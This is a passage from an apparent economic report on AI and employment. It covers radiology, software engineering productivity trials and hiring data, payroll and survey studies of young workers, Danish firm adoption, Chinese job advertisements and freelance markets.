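Critics of the optimistic reading argue that radiology tells us little about other jobs. The supply of radiologists is limited because Congress in 1997 capped the number of training places that the main public programmes will fund, as *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains. With too few radiologists, demand could fall a long way before any of them lost their jobs. Travellers could stop using travel agents once websites sold tickets, but patients cannot legally replace a radiologist's report with an assistive product. An ageing population also needs more scans, regardless of AI.

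These are good objections to using the number of radiologists as the only evidence. But supply is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pay and vacancies rose and waits grew longer, when a fall in demand should have had the opposite effect. Hospitals also found other funding for training and added places despite the cap. Pay might have risen even faster without AI, given how many people needed scans, but the figures cannot show whether it would have.

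Gans defends radiology as a useful test by comparing it to a canary in a coal mine. The canary's survival shows that the air is safe, even though its death might have a cause other than gas. Radiologists are thriving although AI learned one of their tasks early, so he thinks people in other jobs should be more confident.

The lesson from radiology applies only to jobs in similar conditions. Some of these are outside medicine, since other professions also have licensing and liability rules, and many jobs combine tasks that depend on each other. The lesson applies poorly where an employer can use AI without a qualified person's signature. Mousa's example is content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. A reader of her essay objected that rules on payment and approval explain the outcome in radiology better than rising demand does, and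 expected a different outcome for software developers, who lack such protection.

### What would make the number of radiologists fall

The labour needed for each scan probably won't fall much unless regulators and insurers let AI clear some scans alone. As long as a radiologist has to look at every image, even an excellent model saves only part of the reading time. The Swedish trial strengthens the case for relaxing that requirement, at least in screening, where most results are normal and the question is narrow.

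Growth in imaging would also have to slow. The American College of Radiology reports projections that demand will grow by 17 percent for MRI and 25 percent for CT by 2055, much more slowly than in the past decade. If those projections are right and AI cuts hours per study by a third, radiologists would need about 16 percent fewer hours for CT in 2055 than now. The institute behind the projections expects the workforce to be 21 percent larger by then.

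Work could also move to other occupations. Radiologists interpreted 97.3 percent of Medicare patients' CT scans in 2022 but only 33.9 percent of their ultrasounds, with other clinicians interpreting the rest, according to *Imaging Market Share Analysis Shows 28% of Image Interpretation Performed by Non-Radiologists*. If AI supplies the expert part of reading CT scans, primary care doctors might be able to read more of them. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that hospitals will be tempted to replace radiologists in this way for conditions where it is unsafe.

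The number of radiologists could fall through retirements and other departures, without dismissals. If 2.5 percent of about 38,000 radiologists leave each year, hospitals need about 950 new ones to keep the number steady, and they now offer more than 1,400 training places. Cutting those places by more than a third would eventually shrink the profession, but the decline would begin long after the cut because training takes about six years.

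## Software engineering

Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because regulators and insurers require a doctor to sign each report. Nobody needs a licence to write software, so employers can give AI as much of the work as they like. Code is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. Programmers also took up AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else. If high exposure leads to job losses, the losses should appear in software engineering well before radiology.

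A program can run and pass its tests but still solve the wrong problem or expose customers' data. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* cites a finding by the security company Veracode that 45 percent of AI-generated code fails basic security tests. Engineers still have to look for such faults, but this work will shrink if AI gets better at avoiding them.

### The tasks in the job

Software engineers decide what to build, design it, write the code, test it, review each other's changes and keep the finished system running. American statistics divide much of this work between two occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers analyse what users need and plan how the parts of a system will work together, and writing code "is not their primary responsibility". According to the bureau's *Computer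 Programmers*, programmers turn those designs into instructions a computer can follow. The duties overlap in practice, and many developers write code every day.

Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of the software development cycle. This is a rough figure for whole projects, and it is weaker evidence than the observer's record of radiologists' shifts in Vancouver. A junior engineer making small fixes probably spends much more of the week on code than a senior engineer who designs systems.

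Even a rough share gives an idea of how far faster coding can raise output. If coding takes a share s of the work and AI makes it k times as fast, then

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If coding takes 30 percent of an engineer's time (s = 0.30), doubling its speed raises output by 18 percent, and making it instant raises output by 43 percent. The formula assumes that the other tasks take as long as before. AI can also speed up design and testing, which would increase the gain, but a large volume of new code can slow down review.

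### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. In late 2024 the figure was just over a quarter. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, collects this and similar statements. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20 to 30 percent for some projects. At the payments company Stripe, AI agents produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code.

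Google and Microsoft sell AI, so they have a reason to publish high figures. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) made a lower, independent estimate. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that, in the United States, AI wrote 29 percent of new functions in the programming language Python and had raised output by only 3.6 percent.

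The share of code that AI writes differs from the share of an engineer's work that it does. If coding takes 30 percent of an engineer's time and AI writes three quarters of the code without supervision, it frees 22.5 percent of the engineer's week. In practice, engineers spend some of that time reading and correcting the AI's code.

### Experiments on speed

Early trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that originally suggested code as the programmer typed, found large gains on small tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two of them. Peng and colleagues found that Copilot raised productivity by 55.8 percent when developers built a simple web server. Cui and colleagues then ran randomised trials with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and those with Copilot completed 26 percent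 more tasks.

The gains varied considerably around the average. The number of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) rose by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft and by 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gains went mainly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested experienced developers in early 2025. Sixteen open-source programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, so programmers' own reports of their gains are unreliable.

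METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

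Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Other programmers declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

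The change among the original developers suggests that better tools turned a loss into a gain, but ten people are weak evidence of how large the gain was. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI shows they value it, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that reluctance as a measure of time saved.

### From more code to more software

By 2026 many programmers used agents that take an instruction, edit several files and run the tests themselves. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of two such tools. Over about four months, early adopters completed 24 percent more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without the tools, with a range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The researchers based that estimate partly on the output of engineers who used neither tool. The gain was in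 addition to any from the older AI assistants the engineers already had.

Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected their output. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a date three months before the rollout and found no effect, as expected. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. They warn that a completed pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

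In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate the combined effect of successive AI coding tools, up to autonomous agents. The number of commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by 30 percent. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

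The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. With that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights on the two kinds of effort, a standard production formula is

output = (½ × AI effort^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

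If human and AI effort both start at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent if human effort stays the same. Human work is the bottleneck, as in the O-ring model. The ceiling would rise if AI took over more of the steps people do now, so the estimate may not hold for later tools.

Review seems to be one of those steps. *Vibe Coding* describes records on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output.

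### Official figures on jobs and pay

The table shows official figures for four software occupations. The job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and the yearly changes from *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. The projections for programmers and web developers come from Wagedex, which republishes the Bureau's data.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in a year | Median pay | Projected change, 2025–35 |
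|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | +2% | $135,980 | +10% |
| Software testers | 186,740 | −6.5% | $104,300 | +6% |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | −16% | $100,390 | −7% |
| Web developers | 70,190 | −11% | $92,650 | +4% |

The occupation that consists mainly of writing code to someone else's design lost about a sixth of its jobs in a year, while the number of software developers, who also decide what the code should do, grew. This fits the idea that coding is the vulnerable part of the work. But the three shrinking occupations lost a total of about 39,000 jobs, roughly as many as software developers gained, so total employment in the four occupations hardly changed.

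Some programmers may now be counted as developers. The Bureau expects the more skilled programming tasks to shift to developers, and an employer can make that shift by changing a job title. The yearly figures are also less precise than they look, because each estimate pools answers employers gave over three years.

A separate survey of households gives a different result for the same year. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, the number of full-time programmers rose from 325,000 in 2024 to 352,000 in 2025. Its totals are much higher than those from employers, probably because households describe their own work and employers use narrower categories. In the same series, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022, so about four fifths of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Vault, a careers guide, names AI as one of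 several causes of the further decline that official forecasters projected through 2033, along with easier programming tools and cheaper competition from abroad.

Grouping related occupations reduces the problem of changing job titles. Crane and Soto (2026) did this for the Federal Reserve in *AI and Coder Employment*. They found that employment in programming-intensive occupations was still growing, but that since ChatGPT's launch it had grown about 3 percent a year more slowly than they expected from the industries that employ coders. The Decoder reports that the gap opened only in mid-2024 and was widest at firms that write software on contract, which employ around 40 percent of American programmers. Weak bundles should show up first at these firms because their clients have already separated the work from their own staff's jobs.

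Median pay has grown slowly too. Between May 2024 and May 2025 it rose by 2.0 percent for developers and testers combined and 1.7 percent for programmers, compared with 3.0 percent for all occupations. These figures exclude many bonuses, which matter a lot at large technology companies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects strong growth in software developer employment, but its projection has fallen from 17.9 percent for 2023 to 2033 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) to 10 percent for 2025 to 2035. *Employment Projections* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

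### Postings and junior hiring

Software job postings on the job site Indeed more than doubled by 2022 and then fell faster than those in any other field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low*. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, reports that software postings rose almost 15 percent from February 2025 to mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Software postings still remained 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

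The recovery has mostly reached experienced people. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), 69.3 percent of software postings in the first quarter of 2026 were for senior positions, compared with about 14 percent of postings across all occupations. Many of these employers want people who can work with AI. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47 percent of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026. Payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) also show falling employment among the youngest workers in occupations where AI mainly automates tasks.

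By November the recovery had slowed, at least at technology companies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, found that their engineering openings had grown only 2.5 percent in a year and were below their March level. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000.

Openings have risen 44 percent since January 2024, yet hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky takes this to mean that good engineers are getting harder to find, but companies may also be advertising posts they are in no hurry to fill. Hires can also fall without a fall in employment, because companies need fewer replacements when fewer people leave.

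A tool that helps a junior write code faster can also let a senior engineer manage without the junior, which may explain why employers want fewer juniors even though juniors gained most from AI in the early trials. One Microsoft developer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that agents suit experienced people, who can break the work into small pieces and check the results. The developer doubted that juniors could use agents as effectively.

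### Other causes of the hiring slump

Interest rates rose quickly from March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund software that would earn money only years later. Many companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and a company with too many engineers recruits few more, whatever AI can do. These two causes fit the start of the hiring slump better than AI does. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT came out, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

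A tax change took effect at about the same time. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software development, over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of those salaries in the first year, so it owed federal tax on $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. This may have helped the recovery in software postings but probably did not start it, because postings had reached their low point in May and software's share of all postings also rose in most of the other large economies that Indeed studied.

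*AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) points out that India's IT companies are much more likely to report a fall in entry-level hiring than in senior hiring. This is evidence against the idea that junior jobs are missing in America because companies simply moved the work to India's large contractors. American companies could still have moved it to their own offices in India or to other cheaper countries.

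AI is the better explanation for what happened later. The gap that Crane and Soto measured opened in mid-2024, when interest rates had stopped rising and coding tools were improving fast. Their method controls for slow growth in particular industries, but it would not control for companies in every industry having hired too many coders. The shift towards senior staff also fits AI, though companies often cut back on trainees in ordinary downturns. Interest rates and over-hiring probably caused most of the initial fall, and AI has probably held back junior hiring since 2024, though these data cannot separate its effect from the others.

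### Whether cheaper software creates enough demand

Optimists expect cheaper software to make more projects affordable. Engineers would write less code themselves and spend more time specifying what software should do and reviewing what AI produces. Boston University's Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI, 2026) argues that cheaper software has had this effect for decades. Automated testing, cloud computing and free open-source code all cut the labour needed to build a program, but the number of developers still grew because demand for software rose so much.

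This history suggests that demand was elastic enough to protect jobs, but it does not isolate the effect of price. Over the same decades, computers became cheaper and the internet and smartphones created new uses for software, so demand would have grown even if the price of programs had not fallen. A direct estimate would have to compare businesses whose development costs fell by different amounts for reasons unrelated to how much software they wanted.

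App marketplaces provide a more direct test, and the early results are not encouraging. Submissions to Apple's App Store grew 24 percent in 2025 and were 80 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but Demirer and colleagues found no rise in total app usage, perhaps because people have limited time to spend on their phones. However, apps don't represent the whole software market well. Software publishers employ only 10 percent of developers, and many others build systems for banks, manufacturers and other businesses, which may have many postponed projects.

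The programmer Kent Beck explains that a company may prefer to wait if code will be cheaper next year. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to build now and $50,000 in a year. Waiting saves $50,000, so it makes sense if the system would bring in $30,000 during that year but not if it would bring in $80,000. Rapid progress in AI could therefore delay the less valuable projects, which are the ones that cheaper software is supposed to make worthwhile.

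### Whether coding separates from the job

Pessimists think employers can easily separate coding from the rest of an engineer's job. Companies have long given juniors small, well-specified pieces of code to write, and they can now give the same instructions to an AI agent. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, requires teams to show why AI cannot do the work before they ask for more staff. On this view, junior engineering jobs are weak bundles of tasks and senior jobs are stronger ones, so junior hiring falls first.

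The work left for people may also go to other occupations. Rachitsky found that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have risen 75 percent since March 2023, faster than openings for engineers. If specifying software becomes the main human task, companies may give it to product managers. Many people also now build software without an engineer. Vercel, a company whose tools generate code from plain-language requests, says that 63 percent of users of such tools are not developers. Engineers may lose work to these users, as travel agents did when customers began to book for themselves, but many of the new programs would never have justified an engineer's salary.

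Employment among developers has held up so far while openings for beginners have shrunk, so both sides can find support in the figures. This combination may not last. Today's senior engineers learned by writing simple code and having others correct it, so a company that stops hiring juniors relies on other companies to train its future seniors. If seniors become scarce, their pay should rise and employers will have a reason to train beginners again, unless AI can do senior work by then.

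IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and giving juniors more contact with customers, while Salesforce hired no engineers in its last fiscal year.

### Observations that would favour each reading

The most useful comparison over the next few years is between output per developer and the number of developers. If releases per developer keep rising and employment rises too, demand is growing fast enough to offset the productivity gains. Employment growth while productivity stalls would provide little evidence about demand for cheaper software. A fall in employment while businesses use more software than ever would support the pessimists' view, because even strong demand would have failed to prevent job losses.

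Entry-level hiring is a better test of AI's effect now that the tax deduction is back and the over-hiring of 2022 is further in the past. A recovery in junior hiring would suggest that the slump was mostly a correction, or that companies have found new work for beginners. If senior hiring keeps growing for several years and junior hiring does not, AI becomes the more likely cause.

The optimistic case also depends on people using the new software. Rising usage and business spending would support it, while a growing number of unused apps would suggest that the market is nearly saturated. Pay would help distinguish a shortage of engineers from a shortage of jobs. Openings that stay unfilled while pay rises quickly indicate a lack of qualified people, but if pay keeps lagging behind that of other occupations, employers probably have no urgent need to fill those openings.

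## Employment data since 2022

If AI has reduced the hiring of junior programmers, young people in other exposed occupations should also be having trouble finding work. Economists have looked for this pattern in payrolls, tax records, unemployment claims and job advertisements. Most find that AI has had little effect on total employment so far. They disagree about whether AI explains why fewer young people work in exposed jobs.

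### American payrolls

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the newest results of the best-known study. They find no widespread job losses, but young workers in exposed occupations have fallen further behind since the study first came out in August 2025.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The August 2026 version follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure scores, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

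Since 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

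The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in all exposure groups, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. Base pay followed a similar trend in exposed and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

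Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguished between handing a task over to AI and doing it with the AI's help. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude this way. The table shows how employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 differed between occupations with one standard deviation more of one kind of use and occupations with the same total use and the same amount of the other kind. A negative figure means that employment grew more slowly than in the comparison occupations, not necessarily that it fell.

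| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 points |
| 31–34 | −1.7 points | +1.4 points |
| 35–40 | −1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 41–49 | −0.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 50 and over | −0.6 points | +1.5 points |

Three of these estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level: the two for automating use among workers up to 30, and the one for augmenting use among workers in their forties. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part. If high interest rates were the whole explanation, young people should not do so much worse in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude than in those where users work alongside it.

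### Exposure measured by use

Claude's users are not typical workers, which can distort any estimate based on their conversations. To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut estimated how employment changed in exposed occupations after 2022, using 13.1 million yearly observations of individuals from census survey data for 2015 to 2024. They then repeated the calculation ten times, changing only the set of AI conversations from which they measured use.

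With records from Claude's consumer version, the largest estimate of exposure's effect on employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the earliest records and 0.22 points with the latest. The sign of the estimate reversed with records from the version that businesses build into their own software. Computing occupations produce 52 percent of the business conversations, an even larger share than on the consumer version.

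Yin and Ogut then weighted the conversations to match the American workforce. The estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 percent and became indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce, shrank by 42 percent and remained significant.

This does not refute the payroll result, because Yin and Ogut measured how much people in an occupation use AI, while the table above also depends on how they use it. But it is a good reason to repeat the comparison with other companies' data. Conversation records also miss jobs that software has fully replaced. If a firm stops hiring junior clerks because software does all their work, there are no junior clerks whose conversations with Claude could be recorded.

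### Graduates, the pandemic and the choice of firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine several other possible explanations for the payroll gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, but it shrinks most when they adjust for education. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap in employment growth for young workers is 18 percentage points. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, it is 9 points and only weakly significant. In a larger set of firms, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

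This has two possible explanations. Something else, such as pandemic disruption to their studies, may have hurt young graduates, and exposed occupations employ many of them. Or AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Some evidence favours an effect beyond education. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment also fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

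The pandemic also complicates the comparison because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when the gap moved about 13 points in their favour. It has since moved about 30 points against them, about 17 more than a reversal of the 2020 gain would explain. If the decline had been only a correction, it should have stopped around November 2022, when exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position.

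The biggest weakness is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. The firms in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations for the youngest workers from 2022 to 2024.

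| Industries | ADP payrolls | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

ADP's data and the household survey give similar results for office industries but not for schools, hospitals and government. The survey's overall gap is small enough to be due to chance. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, and therefore how it weights survey answers, which may explain part of the difference between the sources. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. ADP's 19 percent shortfall therefore probably overstates the national shortfall. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to small new firms that ADP's sample barely covers.

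Two studies using the Current Population Survey, a smaller household survey that is the source of the official unemployment rate, reached contradictory results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, according to a Brookings review. Dominski and Lee (2025) used exposure scores that they updated for newer AI systems. According to Lund and colleagues, they found that exposure 10 points higher was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and with shorter hours. An effect that large should be easy to see in payroll data for workers of all ages, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a mild slowdown in those data.

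### Danish firms that use AI

Exposure scores do not show which employers have adopted AI, but Danish survey data do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support specialists. The study compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

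On average, using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. There was also no effect on employment at workplaces that encouraged their staff to use chatbots.

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology changes the content of work well before it changes earnings or hours. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, 28 percent of workers used one daily and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers had any AI initiative, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output for errors or writing rules for its use.

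Researchers found that fewer young people were working in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for the decline. If AI were replacing young Danes, one would expect the employers who use it to cut back most on young workers.

The comparison could miss an effect that reaches both adopters and non-adopters. For example, an employer that has not yet adopted AI might still postpone hiring a trainee because it expects to need fewer staff next year. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were widespread.

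*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) covered a longer period and found a different result. It tracked monthly employment until late 2025 at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. The study compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, then compared adopters with non-adopters. After two years, adopters' employment had fallen 6 percent further below trend than non-adopters', and by late 2025 the difference was 11 percent.

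The entire shortfall came from firms that adopted AI and had the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. These firms mainly hired fewer people and did not lay more people off. The shortfall was 25 percent in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent in others, and adoption did not affect wages. Such firms employ too few people to affect total Danish employment. Industries exposed to AI have lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

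The extra year of data may explain part of the disagreement, because the gap between adopters and other firms nearly doubled during 2025. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues used an official survey that asks firms about AI in general. The newer study's benchmark has a weakness because small firms often grow in bursts. A firm that adopted AI at the end of a burst would soon fall behind its earlier path even if AI replaced no one.

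### Average exposure, uneven exposure and growing firms

AI can change the mix of jobs inside a firm without changing the total number much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI applied to workers' tasks at American firms between 2010 and 2023, and found three effects that partly offset one another.

Firms need fewer people in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average, but how the exposure is spread across tasks also matters. Suppose two jobs each consist of two equal tasks. In one job, AI can do all of one task and none of the other. In the other job, AI can do half of each. Average exposure is 50 percent in both, but only the first worker can move entirely to a task AI cannot do. Hampole and colleagues found that, at the same average exposure, demand was higher for workers whose exposure was concentrated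 in a few tasks.

Firms that used AI became more productive and grew, which raised their employment across all occupations. The total effect on employment was small, although employment in exposed occupations fell relative to others. These results fit the bundle models better than a simple count of exposed tasks. But most of the period came before ChatGPT, when AI systems did narrower tasks, such as predicting demand or sorting images. A general system that can do some of every task would leave workers with fewer kinds of work to move into.

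### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Many studies compare exposed and less exposed occupations before and after November 2022 and attribute any difference that appears afterwards to AI. This is reasonable only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that they were already moving apart before that date.

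Researchers used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and in some later quarters it disappeared. But the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the launch, when AI should have started to have an effect.

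Interest rates began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly than others to interest rates, ChatGPT's arrival explained almost none of the remaining variation. When they left interest rates out, the same data showed a large and highly significant effect after the launch. A researcher who ignored interest rates could therefore easily mistake their effect for AI's.

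Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how new workers are faring, because people who have never held a job usually cannot claim. If employers are hiring fewer juniors and keeping their existing staff, as the payroll data suggest, claims may hardly rise. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT's launch. Graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster after the launch. This is evidence against the idea that AI has made such knowledge worthless, though the course data stop in 2017.

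The LinkedIn records of new jobs show when the trouble began, but they end in December 2024, so they can't show why it continued. The payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how strongly each occupation had responded to interest rates in the past, and the gap among young workers hardly changed. But that adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work in 2022. The model that Frank and colleagues used may err in the opposite direction, attributing some of AI's effect to interest rates, because AI was spreading while rates were high.

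Remote work is another possible explanation, since employers may be less willing to take on beginners when nobody is in the office to teach them. According to *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data, the link remained.

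Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but they are less convincing as explanations for its fourth year. AI and remote work are both plausible causes of the later widening among young workers, and none of these studies isolates AI's share.

### Chinese job advertisements

Job advertisements can show whether the tasks inside a job are changing, whereas payrolls and unemployment claims record only occupations. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 752.6 million advertisements from China's five leading recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. They used a language model to build a catalogue of 44,479 tasks from the employers' wording, then searched every advertisement for those tasks. Each task has a score for how much of it a language model could do.

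The catalogue shows that a single exposure score can miss large differences within an occupation. Basic bookkeeping makes up 68 percent of the tasks mentioned in advertisements for the lowest-paid accountants, but 49 percent in those for the highest-paid, where compliance and data analysis take up more of the job.

Occupations made up mostly of exposed tasks lost a substantial part of their share of job advertisements over the period. Exposed tasks also became less common, but decline rose with exposure about 60 percent more steeply across occupations than across broad types of task. Among the occupations that employers kept advertising, the mix of tasks stayed about the same on average, with no systematic removal of exposed tasks.

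Exposed tasks can come to make up a smaller share of advertised work without any job changing. Suppose half of all advertisements are for bookkeepers, whose tasks are 80 percent exposed, and half are for site managers, whose tasks are 20 percent exposed. On average, 50 percent of the advertised work is exposed. If bookkeepers fall to 30 percent of advertisements and site managers rise to 70 percent, while the tasks in each job stay the same, the average falls to 38 percent.

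In China, the number of job openings changed, but the tasks in the remaining ones did not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI changes tasks first and jobs later. If employers usually respond to AI by redesigning jobs, the new tasks should appear in job advertisements. In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found new tasks while employment and hours stayed the same.

Both findings could still be right, because job advertisements describe vacancies, not the work of current staff. A company may give its bookkeeper new duties without advertising, and a manager may reuse an old advertisement for a job that has changed. A redesigned job may also get a new title. If a bookkeeper who now spends her days on analysis leaves, her employer might advertise for an analyst. Chen and colleagues would then record one fewer bookkeeping vacancy and one more analyst vacancy, even though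 the employer had changed the tasks first.

The Chinese figures are also only descriptive. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary slowdown could produce the same pattern. They measured changes in each occupation's share of advertisements, not in the number of vacancies, because the platforms' coverage grew from 30 million advertisements in 2022 to 287 million in 2025. An occupation's share can fall even when employers advertise more of its jobs.

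### Freelance work

On the freelance marketplace Upwork, exposed work declined too, but with many exceptions. Chin and colleagues divided freelance work into 63 categories and compared demand for each with ChatGPT use for the same kind of work. If people use ChatGPT in place of freelancers, categories with heavy use should lose share of postings and the others should gain it. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of the 63 categories followed this pattern. Six gained share despite heavy use, and 14 lost share despite light use.

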